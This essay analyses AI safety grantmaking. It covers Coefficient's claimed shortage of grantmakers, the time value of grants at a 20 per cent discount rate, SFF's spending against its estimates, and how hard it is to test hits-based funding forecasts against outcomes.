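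In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI grantmakers at Coefficient, argued that grantmakers had become scarcer than money. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means the money stays in an account for another year.

This is also a chain estimate, and it depends on what would happen to the money without the grantmaker. If the money would otherwise go out a year later, the grantmaker's contribution is the value of avoiding the delay. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20 per cent a year, granting $30 million one year sooner is worth the same as an extra $6 million of grants today. The grantmaker would add more value by choosing better grants or by enabling new projects that could never have started otherwise. The $30 million figure is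 also close to the average for Coefficient's existing staff, if about 33 people move $1 billion, and an extra person might well move less.

A commenter who has sometimes served as an SFF recommender found the shortage hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including MATS, METR and Apollo Research. SFF brings in temporary recommenders who spend a month or two directing millions of dollars. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it does harm and SFF should stop.

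Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might still lack money for several reasons. It might want funders other than Coefficient, or its next project might do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient might have funded it recently and not have time to look again, or might not have reached it in the queue yet. He also expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders for projects that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than responding to applications.

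The last point answers the commenter's dilemma, because SFF's quick method could be good at supporting known organisations but useless for creating new ones. But the commenter was complaining about a queue of organisations that staff have no time to review. For those, the choice is between a quick grant now and a careful one next year. At a 20 per cent discount rate, waiting is worthwhile only if the extra care makes the grant at least 25 per cent better. That seems plausible for an unknown training programme and less so for another year of funding for METR. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

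A shortage of grantmakers can affect the split between training and research even if nobody intends it to. Coefficient's technical grants in 2025 averaged less than $800,000, and many small projects take more staff time per dollar than one large programme. A rushed funder may therefore expand an established course because it is easy to fund, regardless of the estimates for each causal chain.

### Few comparisons of forecasts with results

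Coefficient's grant investigators record forecasts and track them. But there are few published comparisons between what AI safety funders predicted and what their grants achieved, so outsiders can't tell whether estimates for training have been more inflated than those for research.

Coefficient admits to disappointments in other fields but names no comparable one in AI safety. Its grants for gene-drive technology, which could suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved lives. Most of the pandemic funding that its grantees lobbied for after COVID-19 never arrived.

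Coefficient's 2023 survey of what had influenced people's careers was partly an attempt to evaluate past grants. The survey had no comparison group. Its sample was also a problem, because some respondents came through the organisations whose influence Coefficient wanted to measure, and knowing who was asking may have reminded them of programmes that Coefficient funds. Bergal's team tries to correct for this when it uses the results.

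The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimates its spending before each grant round. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the fund's 2025 results cover twelve rounds since 2019. Total grants exceeded the top of the estimate in nine of them, including every round since late 2022. SFF was free to spend less, so the pattern probably reflects Tallinn's willingness to give more when he sees good applications. The totals don't show whether the grants worked.

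Funders can evaluate grants better when the results are easy to count. One grant programme for organisations that raise money for charity reported that ten grantees raised about $14 million in 2025. After adjusting for the quality of the charities and for what donors would have given anyway, it estimated a return of about five times its spending. Most grantees met or beat its original forecasts. A training programme could count the alumni who work in AI safety almost as easily, but it would be harder to measure how much their work achieved.

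Hits-based giving makes evaluation slower, because most grants should fail even if the forecasts are right. Suppose a funder estimates that each of ten projects has a 10 per cent chance of success, and all ten fail. That would happen 35 per cent of the time if the forecasts were correct and 82 per cent of the time if the true chance were 2 per cent, so ten failures are only weak evidence that the funder was too optimistic. One success or none among 50 such projects would be much stronger evidence, because it would happen 3 per cent of the time if the forecasts were correct and 74 per cent if the true chance were 2 per cent. Coefficient made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, enough to test its forecasts this way once the projects have had time to succeed or fail.
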